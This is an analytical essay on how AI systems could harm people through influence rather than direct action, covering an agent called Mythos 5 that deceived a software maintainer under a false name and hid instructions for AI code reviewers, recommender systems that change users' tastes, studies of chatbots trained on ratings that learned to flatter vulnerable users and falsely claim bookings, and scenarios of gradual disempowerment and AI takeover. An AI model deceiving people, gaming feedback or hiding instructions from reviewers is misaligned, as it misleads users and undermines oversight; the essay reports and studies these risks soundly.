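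People can also keep a machine running without agreeing to what it does. Engineers at a power station supply a whole region and can't tell which computer there is writing to a maintainer under a false name. Cutting the power to a large data centre would disrupt any hospitals and shops that depended on the centre. To refuse, people have to know that something is wrong, find out which machine is responsible and accept the disruption caused by stopping it. An agent that deceives them makes the first two steps harder.

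Fix thinks AI tools are dangerous when people misuse them, and Harari would reply that AI can get people to act for it. The Future of Life Institute makes the same point with its example of an AI that pays people who don't know what they are working for. Such an AI only has to hire someone for an hour, which is much easier than getting a self-repairing body of its own.

Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, makes a different argument from embodiment, drawing much the same contrast as Marshall did between a rabbit and an AI. He told Quanta Magazine that an AI would need a body to care about surviving, and by a body he meant a system that could fall apart if it made bad choices. He imagines a robot that overheats when it works and so asks whether a job could wait until tomorrow. If he is right, today's language models have no survival drive, but they can still do harm. Mythos 5 had nothing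 of its own to look after and kept bothering the maintainer until its run ended, whereas Di Paolo's robot might have stopped to cool down.

### One mistake or lasting cooperation

How well people's refusals protect against an agent depends on how many people it needs. Suppose it asks n people for help, and each agrees independently with probability p. The agent succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ if it needs only one of them, and pⁿ if it needs them all.

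| Whom the agent needs | Chance that each person goes along | Chance that the agent succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of 100 people | 1% | 63% |
| Any one of 500 people | 1% | 99% |
| All of 10 people | 90% | 35% |
| All of 50 people | 90% | 0.5% |

An agent can steal a password, get a malicious change into a popular program or have a false invoice paid if one person makes a mistake, so it can succeed even when almost everyone is careful. Building a new weapon, running a data centre for years and keeping a government in power all require many people to keep cooperating, and a few refusals can be enough to stop them.

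The average shift of 16 points in the persuasion experiments matters for an election, where many people have to act. It is a poor guide to the risk from an agent that writes to 500 people and needs only the most trusting of them to act. Deception suits this kind of harm because the lie has to last only until someone clicks. A project that takes years gives people many chances to discover a lie, so an agent would probably have to pay people or convince them that the work was worth doing.

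People influence each other's decisions, which can hinder or help a system that acts through them. One person's warning makes the others more careful, as when a developer spoke up about the malicious code before the maintainer had approved anything. A convincing lie that spreads through a group makes people less careful. AISI thought the margin between failure and success had sometimes been narrow, because it depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

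In some cases, there may be no person involved who could refuse. According to XenoSpectrum, in five of the other eight Mythos 5 runs that Anthropic examined, the agents expected an AI to review their code and tried to hide instructions for the reviewer in it. If companies leave such reviews to AI, an agent could get malicious code accepted without having to fool a person.

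## How systems trained on people's reactions change people

Mythos 5 lied to the maintainer to get him to approve its code. A system can also change people without trying to get a particular action from them. If it learns from clicks or ratings, it will do more of whatever increases them, and people sometimes click more because the system has changed what they like or believe.

### A user whose tastes can change

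Suppose a video app shows a user one video each round and scores a point if she clicks. It can show her either cookery videos or angry political commentary. She clicks on 60% of the cookery videos, and they don't change her tastes, so the app averages 0.6 points a round by showing them. At first she clicks on 40% of the commentary, but after three rounds of it she has come to like it and clicks on 90%.

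| Rounds | Total from A | Total from B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.5 |

An app that plans one round ahead picks A, which scores 0.6 to B's 0.4. An app that plans ten rounds ahead picks B, which scores 7.5 to A's 6.0. B scores higher over any horizon longer than five rounds. Neither app has a survival drive, and nobody gave either one the aim of changing anyone. The objective leaves out her tastes, and changing them raises the score, as with the drivers' rest in the delivery example.

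The ten-round app is a borderline case of influence as a by-product. It would choose A if her tastes couldn't change, so its plan depends partly on that change, much as an agent's plan could depend on the caretaker's tiredness. The clearest cases of by-product influence come from systems that don't look ahead at all.

A short horizon makes the change less likely but doesn't rule it out. Suppose the one-round app occasionally shows an unpromising video to find out what she likes, and happens to show her commentary three times. This accidentally changes her tastes. From then on the app compares 0.9 with 0.6 and always picks B, which she now prefers.

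### Short-sighted systems that act as if they planned ahead

A recommender can predict clicks better by learning more about its users or by changing them so that they are easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when systems learn to change their users. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve the system's score, and hidden if the system wouldn't learn that behaviour even with unlimited training. In the video example, the incentive to change the user's tastes is present for both apps but hidden from the one-round app.

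Krueger and colleagues tested whether a change in the training method could reveal a hidden incentive. They built a simple game in which a learner plays against its past self. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point. A learner that always cooperates does better in the long run, but one that maximizes only its current reward should never cooperate. Ordinary short-sighted learners behaved as expected.

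The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with slightly modified copies of the best fifth, changing only their settings. The rewards did not change, and each learner was still trained to maximize only its reward in the present round. But in large groups, many learners came to cooperate. One likely reason is that learners that had cooperated earlier were receiving the benefit when the method compared results, so it copied them.

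A company could get the same result by comparing versions of a product. Suppose it runs twenty versions of the one-round app, and a fault makes one of them overrate commentary. After ten rounds, the faulty version has 7.5 points and the others have 6.0, so the company releases the faulty version to everyone. No version planned beyond one round, but the company compared them over ten rounds and chose the one that had changed its users.

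The incentive can also show up without comparison between learners. In the same game, a standard method called Q-learning, set to maximize only the present reward, kept cooperating in three out of five runs. The learner's last and present actions were usually the same, so cooperating seemed to go with high rewards.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where readers became more interested in whatever topic the site put at the top, and came back more often if they liked it. With population-based training, the site learned to predict clicks sooner, and its readers' interests changed faster and further. The mix of readers also changed, usually until only one type was left. A site can therefore improve its predictions by driving away readers who are hard to predict, without changing anyone's mind.

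The researchers built these effects into the simulation, so it can't show how strong they are on a real news site. It does show that two sites with the same objective can affect readers differently if their owners train them differently. The researchers tried moving learners between copies of the environment so that no learner could benefit from changes it had made. This mostly worked in the simple game but not on the simulated news site.

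### Measuring a change before it happens

Designers could estimate how a feed would change people and penalize the feed for those changes, instead of hiding the incentive to cause them. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes doing this with a model trained on records of what a feed offered people and what they chose. The model infers each person's tastes from those choices and learns how tastes tend to change. Designers can then simulate how the same people would change under a new feed before releasing it.

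The simulation predicts how people's tastes will change but doesn't show whether the change is bad. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare the predicted tastes with others they consider fairly safe, including the tastes people started with and the tastes they would have developed if the feed had chosen content at random. The researchers use random content as a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

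In the video example, ten rounds of commentary are worth 0.4 × 10 = 4.0 by the user's original tastes, and ten rounds of cookery are worth 6.0. If a random feed wouldn't have changed her tastes, an app that gives equal weight to her current, original and random-feed tastes scores cookery at 6.0 + 6.0 + 6.0 = 18.0 and commentary at 7.5 + 4.0 + 4.0 = 15.5, so it picks cookery even though it looks ten rounds ahead.

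Carroll and colleagues found the same pattern with simulated users. The table shows how valuable the content was to users on average, judged by each set of tastes.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-sighted, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

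The long-sighted recommender got the most engagement, but its users ended up with content that had slightly negative value by their original tastes. The penalty reversed this effect but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call that loss slight, but a company that depends on advertising revenue might disagree.

The simulation was designed to reward changing users' tastes, by making users with certain tastes easier to predict. It left out beliefs and friends, which also shape real tastes. When the work was published, nobody had measured how often recommender systems cause harmful changes in practice.

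### Forecasts that make themselves true

A system can change people even if its only job is to predict them. The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this made economic forecasting impossible, according to *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of research on the problem. If a forecaster has enough authority, people act on the forecast and change the outcome it predicted. A forecast of heavy traffic can be self-negating, since drivers who see it take another road. Other forecasts are self-fulfilling. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of the property website Zillow, whose estimates of house prices directly affect what houses sell for.

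Later scholars answered Morgenstern by showing that forecasters can account for the effect of their own forecasts. Suppose 20% of a town would go to a fair if nobody forecast the attendance, and each percentage point in the forecast raises attendance by half a point. If the forecast is 20%, then 30% of the town comes. If the forecaster predicts 30% the next year, 35% comes. Repeating the process brings the forecast closer to 40%, which is exactly right because 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 40. A forecast that remains accurate after people react to it exists as long as attendance doesn't jump suddenly when the forecast changes slightly.

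*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes this cycle in machine learning, in which a model's predictions change the world, the changed world produces new data, and developers retrain the model on those data. Researchers measure a model's *performative risk*, roughly how badly it predicts in the world its own predictions help create. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field's aim as finding methods whose models do well in that world. A model can predict well there and still leave people worse off.

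Suppose 10% of a group of borrowers default on their loans at the ordinary interest rate, and 30% default at a higher rate because the payments are harder to meet. A lender charges the higher rate whenever its model predicts that more than 20% will default. If the model predicts 30%, the lender charges the higher rate and 30% default. If it predicts 10%, the lender charges the ordinary rate and 10% default. Both predictions are accurate, so accuracy gives the lender no reason to prefer the one that leads to fewer defaults.

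Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions affect them, but that accurate predictions are often undesirable. A prediction can also do good by turning out wrong, as when an alarm warns a driver about a crash and she brakes in time.

A feed that only predicts clicks can work like the lender's model. It predicts that a user will like commentary and shows her commentary, and her clicks match the prediction. The data don't show whether she already liked commentary or came to like it because of the feed.

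### What flattery does to people's judgement

Chatbots give people opinions about their own behaviour, which feeds mostly don't. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The best evidence that it changes people comes from randomised trials in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026).

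The researchers first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people. One test used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where forum users had judged the author to be in the wrong, but the models took the author's side in 51% of cases.

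Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then compared flattering replies with more critical ones. In two, people imagined being in a dispute from the forum and read a single reply. In the third, people discussed a dispute from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much the flattering replies changed people's ratings compared with the critical ones.

| Experiment | Feeling of being in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
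|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real dispute | +25% | −10% |

The effect was smallest in the most realistic experiment, but any change is notable there because people had their own memories of the dispute. Telling people that a reply came from an AI didn't protect them, and neither did a colder style. The effect was stronger in people who thought the adviser was objective. In an earlier version of the study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) also found that the flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the dispute or consider their point of view.

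These results have limits. The experiments compared two kinds of chatbot, so part of the difference may come from the critical chatbot talking people out of views they would otherwise have kept. For the live chats, the researchers had asked for ambiguous disputes, so nobody knew who was in the right. The researchers also measured people's intentions right after one conversation, not whether anyone apologised a week later.

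People trusted the flattering chatbot more, thought its answers were better and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues argue that these reactions reinforce the flattery, because users return to models that flatter them, companies have little reason to risk losing those users, and training on users' ratings makes the models flatter more.

### How often it happens in real conversations

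A trial can measure the effects of flattery, but not how often people encounter it in daily life. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and the team used Claude models to classify the conversations so that no person had to read them.

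One study looked for three kinds of risk in chatbot conversations: that a user would come to believe something false, hand over moral judgements to the AI, or let it make decisions that ought to reflect the user's own values. The most common severe risk was false belief, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 daily. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

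Most of these are risks, not harms. Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had adopted and acted on a false belief in about one conversation in 2,000. Some users came to believe that a conspiracy was watching them, then ended relationships or prepared public announcements. In about one conversation in 5,600, a user acted on the AI's words in a way that didn't seem to reflect their own values. Some sent messages that Claude had written for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true figures could be higher, since people don't always return to tell a chatbot what happened next, or lower, if some users would have done the same without it.

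Most often, a user asked the AI to confirm a suspicion, the AI agreed emphatically, and the user built on its answer. The AI rarely invented the false beliefs itself, so it is hard to say how much it changed anyone. Someone who already suspected a plot might have found encouragement on a forum, although someone there would probably also have disagreed.

The conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those where users had adopted false beliefs. Conversations where users had acted against their own values got a much lower share. Someone who still holds a false belief can't regret it the way they might regret a message they sent. This is good support for the third premise of thesis B, that people may fail to correct a change because it affects the judgement they would use to correct it.

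The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe risks rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Newer models may have contributed, but vulnerable people may also have become more likely to use Claude or to rate it. Sharma and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations.

### Whether training on approval causes the flattery

Showing that training produces flattery takes more evidence than the fact that people like it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues ran the most direct experiment in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by today's standards that Meta had already trained to be safe, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a second model that played the users.

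In one setting, users talked to the chatbot about temptations such as drugs, and some approved when it encouraged them to give in. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to do so. The researchers then made only 2% of the users approve of such answers and gave those users backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Without any instruction to look for vulnerable people, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and give everyone else sensible advice, because that got the best ratings from both groups.

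In another setting, the chatbot had to book tickets with a broken tool, and users couldn't see the error. It learned to claim that it had made the booking. When the researchers used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but began talking people out of their trips instead. Adding examples of safe behaviour, even as much as 75% of the data, did little to reduce the harm, though it improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests.

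The model needed almost no foresight, because the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When it wrote out its reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful answers as good for the user, much as Mythos 5 found reasons to think its targets weren't real.

The main weakness is that the users were simulated. The researchers decided what these users would reward, so the experiment shows what training does if some people give such ratings, not how many people do. The 2% finding reduces this weakness, because the ratings of a small minority can be enough.

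On 25 April 2025, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that endorsed harmful and delusional statements. The company soon withdrew the update and acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had been "overly flattering or agreeable". In an explanation reproduced on its community forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it used ratings from users to shape the model's behaviour and had focused too much on short-term feedback.

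This is the company's own account of its mistake, and it doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from the rest of the update, but it fits the experiment well. It also shows that people can notice this kind of influence and reverse it quickly, at least when the flattery is obvious. A model that flattered only 2% of its users might have stayed in use much longer.

OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which should help when people later regret what a chatbot led them to do. But in the video example, the app chose commentary because it looked further ahead, and after ten rounds the user would say she was satisfied. The Claude ratings suggest a similar limit, because people who had adopted false beliefs were still pleased with the conversation.

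Training on people's preferences doesn't always make models worse. Sharma and colleagues tested a *preference model*, which scores a chatbot's answers during training. Anthropic had trained this one to give higher scores to helpful, honest and harmless answers. For each of 360 prompts designed to invite harmful influence, they generated 32 answers and selected the one the preference model scored highest. The selected answers were about as likely to carry a risk as the answers in general, so the scoring didn't encourage harmful influence but did little to prevent it.

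### Experiments on social media feeds

Social media feeds have been optimised for attention much longer than chatbots have, but two of the largest experiments on them found no measurable effect on users' political attitudes. They were part of a project that Meta ran with outside academics on its platforms, Facebook and Instagram, around the 2020 US election. In one, published in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues showed randomly chosen users posts in chronological order instead of a ranked feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. In the other, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut what people saw from like-minded sources by about a third.

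Two more recent experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move posts hostile to political opponents up or down people's feeds during the 2024 campaign. After ten days, people who saw less hostility felt warmer towards the other party and those who saw more felt colder, by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

In a 2023 experiment, Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) assigned people to X's ranked feed or a chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched to the ranked feed used X more and moved towards more conservative positions on several issues. Their party loyalty and feelings about the other party didn't change significantly. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them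 after the ranking stopped.

This may help explain the results from 2020. Guess and colleagues turned off the ranking for people who had already used it for a long time. If a feed changes whom people follow or what they like, turning it off doesn't undo the change, just as the user in the video example would still like commentary if the app went back to showing cookery. So finding no change after three months without ranking doesn't show that the ranking never had an effect. The platforms and years also differ, so part of the disagreement may come from X being unlike Facebook.

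These experiments are good evidence that the order of posts can affect attitudes, at least slightly. But none of them shows that a feed changed people because doing so earned more clicks, as in the video example. Piccardi and colleagues chose the ranking themselves, and X's ranking may have favoured conservative posts because people clicked on them or because of decisions at the company. The claim that feeds learn to make their users easier to please still rests mainly on simulations.

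### People choose what they like

A critic might say that a feed only gives people what they want, and that calling this harm disrespects them. Nobody forces the user in the video example to click. Sharma and colleagues found that users usually asked for the confirmation, verdict or script they received. The researchers also accept that relying on someone else's judgement isn't always bad. Patients, for example, rely on their doctors' judgement.

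A person's choices are good evidence of what she likes now, but they can't justify the process that changed her preferences. The user preferred cookery in round one and commentary by round ten. Judging by her choices therefore gives a different answer depending on when one asks, and the app's decision in round one determines her later answer. The critic's argument works better when people know about the change and want it, as when someone asks an app to help her learn to enjoy classical music.

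The critic is right, though, that keeping people's tastes fixed would be a poor aim. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between removing a system's incentive to change people and giving it an incentive to keep them the same. They prefer the first, because people should be able to change their minds when they hear a good argument. A system with an incentive to preserve people's opinions might hide that argument from them.

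### Small effects and old media

Another objection is that the measured effects are small. A shift of 2 points out of 100 is too small to make someone hate a neighbour, and severe risks appeared in fewer than one Claude conversation in a thousand. These figures are a fair answer to the claim that feeds and chatbots already control what people think.

These experiments are less informative about what happens over years. Multiplying a ten-day effect by 36 doesn't give the effect of a year, because the effect might fade, level off or grow. Most experiments also change the feed for some people while everyone around them keeps the old one. If a ranking rewards anger, journalists and politicians may write angrier posts, which people in both groups would see, so comparing the groups would miss this effect. The effect on the whole of society could therefore be larger than the measured one, though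 the experiments don't show that it is.

Newspapers, teachers and novels change people too, and few people want them to stop. Carroll and colleagues accept that every feed, even a random one, affects people's tastes, so designers are choosing an influence whether or not they think about it. But the influence of older media is easier to notice. A newspaper prints the same front page for everyone, so critics can read it and complain. A chatbot that learned to encourage only its most dependent users, like the one Williams and colleagues trained, would look fine to nearly everyone who checked it. An editor also usually knows what opinion the paper is promoting, while a company that optimises for clicks may not know how its feed is changing people.

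### What makes a change in preferences a harm

If some changes are fine and others aren't, we need a way to tell them apart. Judging the result by the person's original tastes is simple but treats all growth as damage. Comparing it with the tastes she would have developed under a random feed allows for some growth, but there is nothing especially good about what people come to like at random.

Sharma and colleagues assess whether a person's beliefs are accurate, whether her value judgements are really her own, and whether her actions fit her values. By this standard, losing a skill isn't a harm in itself, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because she has GPS is no worse off. It is hard to say which values are really a person's own, since everyone gets their values partly from other people.

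A simpler test is to ask the person afterwards whether she is glad she changed. Three imaginary users show where each test works and fails.

| What the system changed | By her original tastes | Are her beliefs accurate? | Is she glad afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She comes to love long jazz pieces | Worse off | Yes | Yes |
| She comes to believe her neighbours are spying on her | Worse off | No | Yes |
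| She checks the app fifty times a day | Worse off | Yes | No |

Judged by her original tastes, all three changes are harmful, including the jazz. Asking whether she believes anything false identifies the imaginary spies but not the compulsive checking, while asking whether she is glad of the change identifies the checking but not the spies. Using the last two tests together gives the right answer in all three cases, but it wouldn't always. The user who acquired a taste for angry commentary might believe nothing false and be glad she had found it, even if she now enjoyed despising people she used to like. We can call that a harm only if we say that contempt is bad for her or for the people she despises, whatever she thinks about it.

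Companies can build some of these tests into training, but a test that a system is trained to pass becomes another proxy objective. A system rewarded when users say they are glad could earn that reward by helping them live as they want to or by making them easier to please.

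## Whether influence on people could lead to catastrophe, and whether it is the greater danger

A feed that shifts people's feelings by 2 points out of 100 is far from a catastrophe. For Thesis B to hold, AI's effects on people must also add up to something much worse, and that outcome must be worse than anything an AI would do by direct action.

### Christiano's two scenarios

In *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) described how small effects might add up. He thinks failure would more likely take one of two forms, which he calls "going out with a whimper" and "going out with a bang," than match the familiar image of a malicious AI that takes its makers by surprise and quickly overpowers everyone.

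Christiano's "whimper" scenario starts from the fact that trial and error works best on goals people can measure quickly. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. If it wants to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, it has no quick way to measure whether it succeeded. Christiano expects AI to widen the gap between these two kinds of goals, because it can search through a huge number of strategies for any goal that can be scored.

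Institutions already rely on measurable proxies for their goals. A police force is supposed to keep people safe, but it measures complaints, reported crime and how safe people say they feel. Christiano expects powerful optimisation to improve these numbers eventually by hiding failures, suppressing complaints and creating a false sense of security. He also expects companies to raise their profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. In his account, people would correct the proxies until the corrections became too complicated for them, and then give that job to AI as well.

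In the delivery example, the drivers lost their rest because the proxy left it out. Many of Christiano's proxies have an additional problem because they measure what people believe. The software can score higher by misleading the people who are supposed to check it, as if the manager's Friday report came from a program that had learned which reports she likes.

He doubts there would be a clear moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People would get richer for a time, and experts could honestly disagree about whether the situation was good or bad. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals economically and militarily.

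The bang requires AI systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever scores well, and a system that wanted influence would score well because doing good work is an effective way to gain influence. Training might therefore fail to distinguish this system from one that simply does what people want. Influence-seeking systems would behave well until a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack left people unable to recover from a widespread failure of automation, at which point the systems would have no more reason to cooperate.

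Christiano found it very plausible that training would produce influence-seeking systems by default, though he didn't know how often. He saw some reason for hope because training changes systems gradually, so they might learn to do roughly the right thing before they were clever enough to benefit from seeking influence.

The whimper is a good example of thesis B, but the bang is a weaker one. In a comment on the post, the researcher Carl Shulman said he thought Christiano's wording misled readers into believing that the bang wouldn't involve robot armies. Shulman argued that any effective army would consist of robots by then, so AI systems in conflict with humanity would have military force that people couldn't overcome.

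### How people could lose their leverage

Christiano described what happens if people fail to make AI do what they intend. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control even if they succeed. *Gradual disempowerment* is the step-by-step loss of human influence over society as AI replaces people in economic, cultural and political roles.

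The argument starts from the idea that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people to work and think for them. The second reason is easy to miss because it has held in every society so far. A government that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has to keep enough of them willing to cooperate. If AI does this work, the government can ignore them.

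The process could run as follows:

1. **Economy:** AI becomes better than people at most jobs. Companies replace workers, then let AI make business decisions too, and people lose both income and influence.
2. **Culture:** AI produces more and more of what people read, watch and talk about. Ideas can then spread because they exploit people's weaknesses, whether or not they do anyone any good.
3. **State:** A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. It becomes efficient, but people have no real way to take part in it.

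Each change makes the others harder to reverse. People without jobs can't strike, for example, and they find it harder to organise a protest if their government uses AI to shape what they believe. In this account, no AI system has to disobey anyone or want power. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

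Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a rough test of the third step, since their governments also need little from their citizens. Many are autocracies, but Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, perhaps because its institutions were already strong. It seems that when citizens lose economic leverage, their government can ignore them more easily but won't necessarily do so.

Getting from lost influence to catastrophe also takes a further step. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a case in which people lose their jobs to AI and can no longer afford what they need to survive. This depends on nobody giving them a share of the wealth. An extremely rich society could look after people who had no say in it, but they would then depend on the goodwill of the people or AI systems in charge.

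### How small harms could accumulate

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. A *decisive* risk comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An *accumulative* risk comes from many smaller disruptions that weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

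Invented numbers can illustrate when harms accumulate. Suppose AI does 3 units of damage to a country's institutions every year, and people can repair 4. The damage never builds up. Suppose AI also makes repair harder, so that the amount people can repair falls by half a unit each year. They still keep up for three years, but in year four they can repair only 2.5 units. By the end of year seven, 5 units remain unrepaired.

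If a sudden shock adds 5 units of harm in year one, 4 are left at the end of the year. The same shock in year seven leaves 10. If institutions collapse at 10 units, only the later shock destroys them. Small harms can therefore lead to catastrophe only if they weaken whatever repairs them, which is why thesis B needs its third premise, that people may fail to notice or correct what AI is doing to them.

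Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has destroyed trust in governments. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust one another can't organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

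This supports thesis B less than it first appears to. She distinguishes between one cause and many, and several of the many are direct action or misuse, including the cyberattack and private laboratories that use AI to make deadlier pathogens. Influence on people mainly explains why they can't recover.

She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Although the pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread across the world, it gives little reason to think the world can't recover from one.

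### Taking over from within

In the Noema interview *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, Harari argues that AI wouldn't need to build anything of its own to become powerful. He compares it to the best corporate tax lawyer in the United States, who would be weaker than any lion in the savannah but, within the legal system, is more powerful than all the lions in the world, because that system turns documents into action. AI likewise couldn't raise an army in the wilderness, but it could have immense power inside a bank or a ministry.

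"It's the AI bureaucrats, not the Terminators, that will be calling the shots," he says. He expects billions of them in hospitals, schools and armies, and he thinks companies are wrong to promise that they could simply shut them down. Companies could stop one faulty system, but he compares shutting down every health service and military at once to pulling the plug on the Industrial Revolution.

Harari called the AI systems of the time "idiots" outside one narrow field. That doesn't describe the agents companies now use for many kinds of office work, but his argument doesn't depend on it, since a narrow system can also do harm if it is given the right role. His claim that social media algorithms have already put American democracy in danger goes well beyond the evidence, because the experiments on feeds found modest effects at most.

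One of Harari's examples shows how hard it can be to say who is in control. He had heard two accounts of how Israel's military used AI to select targets in Gaza. In one, people bombed what the AI recommended with very little checking. In the other, analysts reviewed each recommendation thoroughly. He didn't know which to believe and thought that practice had probably varied during the war. A person makes the final decision in both accounts, so neither is direct action as defined here. But if the person approves everything, the result is much the same as if the AI had acted alone.

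### Whether people would push back

All these accounts need people to go along with the change, or at least fail to stop it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks this makes them unrealistic. He criticises Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, for including only feedback that makes things worse. New technology has often provoked organised resistance, from the Luddites who broke textile machines in 1811–12 to the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI.

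He also doubts that the process would be the same everywhere. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, while China's government keeps tighter control over both AI and public debate. But Christiano expected countries that slowed down to lose out to those that didn't. How well this answers the objection depends on how much of an advantage the others gain and whether countries can agree to slow down together.

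Predictions of disempowerment could even help to prevent it, just as a forecast of heavy traffic can reduce congestion by leading drivers to change their plans. Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for the point at which people's expectations about advanced AI change society enough to alter how AI develops.

But Jedlička's historical cases don't fully answer Kulveit and colleagues. The screenwriters had power because studios still needed their scripts. In gradual disempowerment, employers and governments stop needing people, so a strike would put no pressure on anyone. Resistance therefore seems most likely to succeed early, while people still do most of the work. Jedlička shows that a smooth slide into disempowerment is unlikely, but he doesn't show that people would win. He accepts that governments might suppress a revolt and that a conflict could leave the existing order stronger.

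The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and over a similar length of time. After a method is invented, companies still have to build products with it and reorganise their work around them, which can take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge and more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI. They also predict that AI won't become much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

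The 2026 finding that AI raised more money than professional canvassers counts slightly against the last prediction, but a small gift to charity hardly goes against the donor's interests. The point about slow adoption is stronger. Slow adoption gives courts, regulators and voters time to correct mistakes, and it makes Kasirzadeh's date of 2040 look early.

But slow adoption doesn't refute Kulveit and colleagues, because they expect people to lose influence through adoption itself. A country that took fifty years to replace its officials with AI would still end up without human officials. The main disagreement is about whether supervision would remain meaningful. Narayanan and Kapoor are right if supervisors understand the work and can refuse a bad decision, but supervisors who approve whatever appears on the screen have only formal control.

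### Honest advisers

A more recent reply is that AI advisers could warn people before they gave up control. Suppose everyone has an adviser that is capable, truthful and on their side. A minister could ask whether a new policy would leave citizens powerless, and voters could ask whether the minister was misleading them. If some companies behaved badly, others could take them to court. On this view, people would have to be remarkably careless to give up control despite the warnings.

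This is a good answer to the whimper, in which people lose control because they no longer understand what is happening. It works less well when people understand the problem but can't solve it alone. Suppose two rival companies must each decide whether to keep people in charge or let AI make the decisions. The table shows one company's profit.

| | Rival keeps people in charge | Rival lets AI decide |
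|---|---|---|
| **Company keeps people in charge** | 10 | 5 |
| **Company lets AI decide** | 12 | 8 |

An honest adviser would tell each owner that letting AI decide pays more whatever the rival does, since 12 is more than 10 and 8 is more than 5. It would add that if both owners do this, each will earn 8 instead of 10, and people will no longer run either company. Knowing this doesn't help an owner who has to choose alone. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors makes the general point that even fully aligned personal AI representatives won't necessarily solve collective action problems in people's favour.

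The two owners could sign a contract, and honest advisers might make it easier to write and enforce. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the few dozen people who control the leading countries and AI companies are in roughly the same position, and that it's unclear why they would compete so fiercely that they lost their own power. The essay takes seriously a different risk, that these few people would keep their power while everyone else lost theirs.

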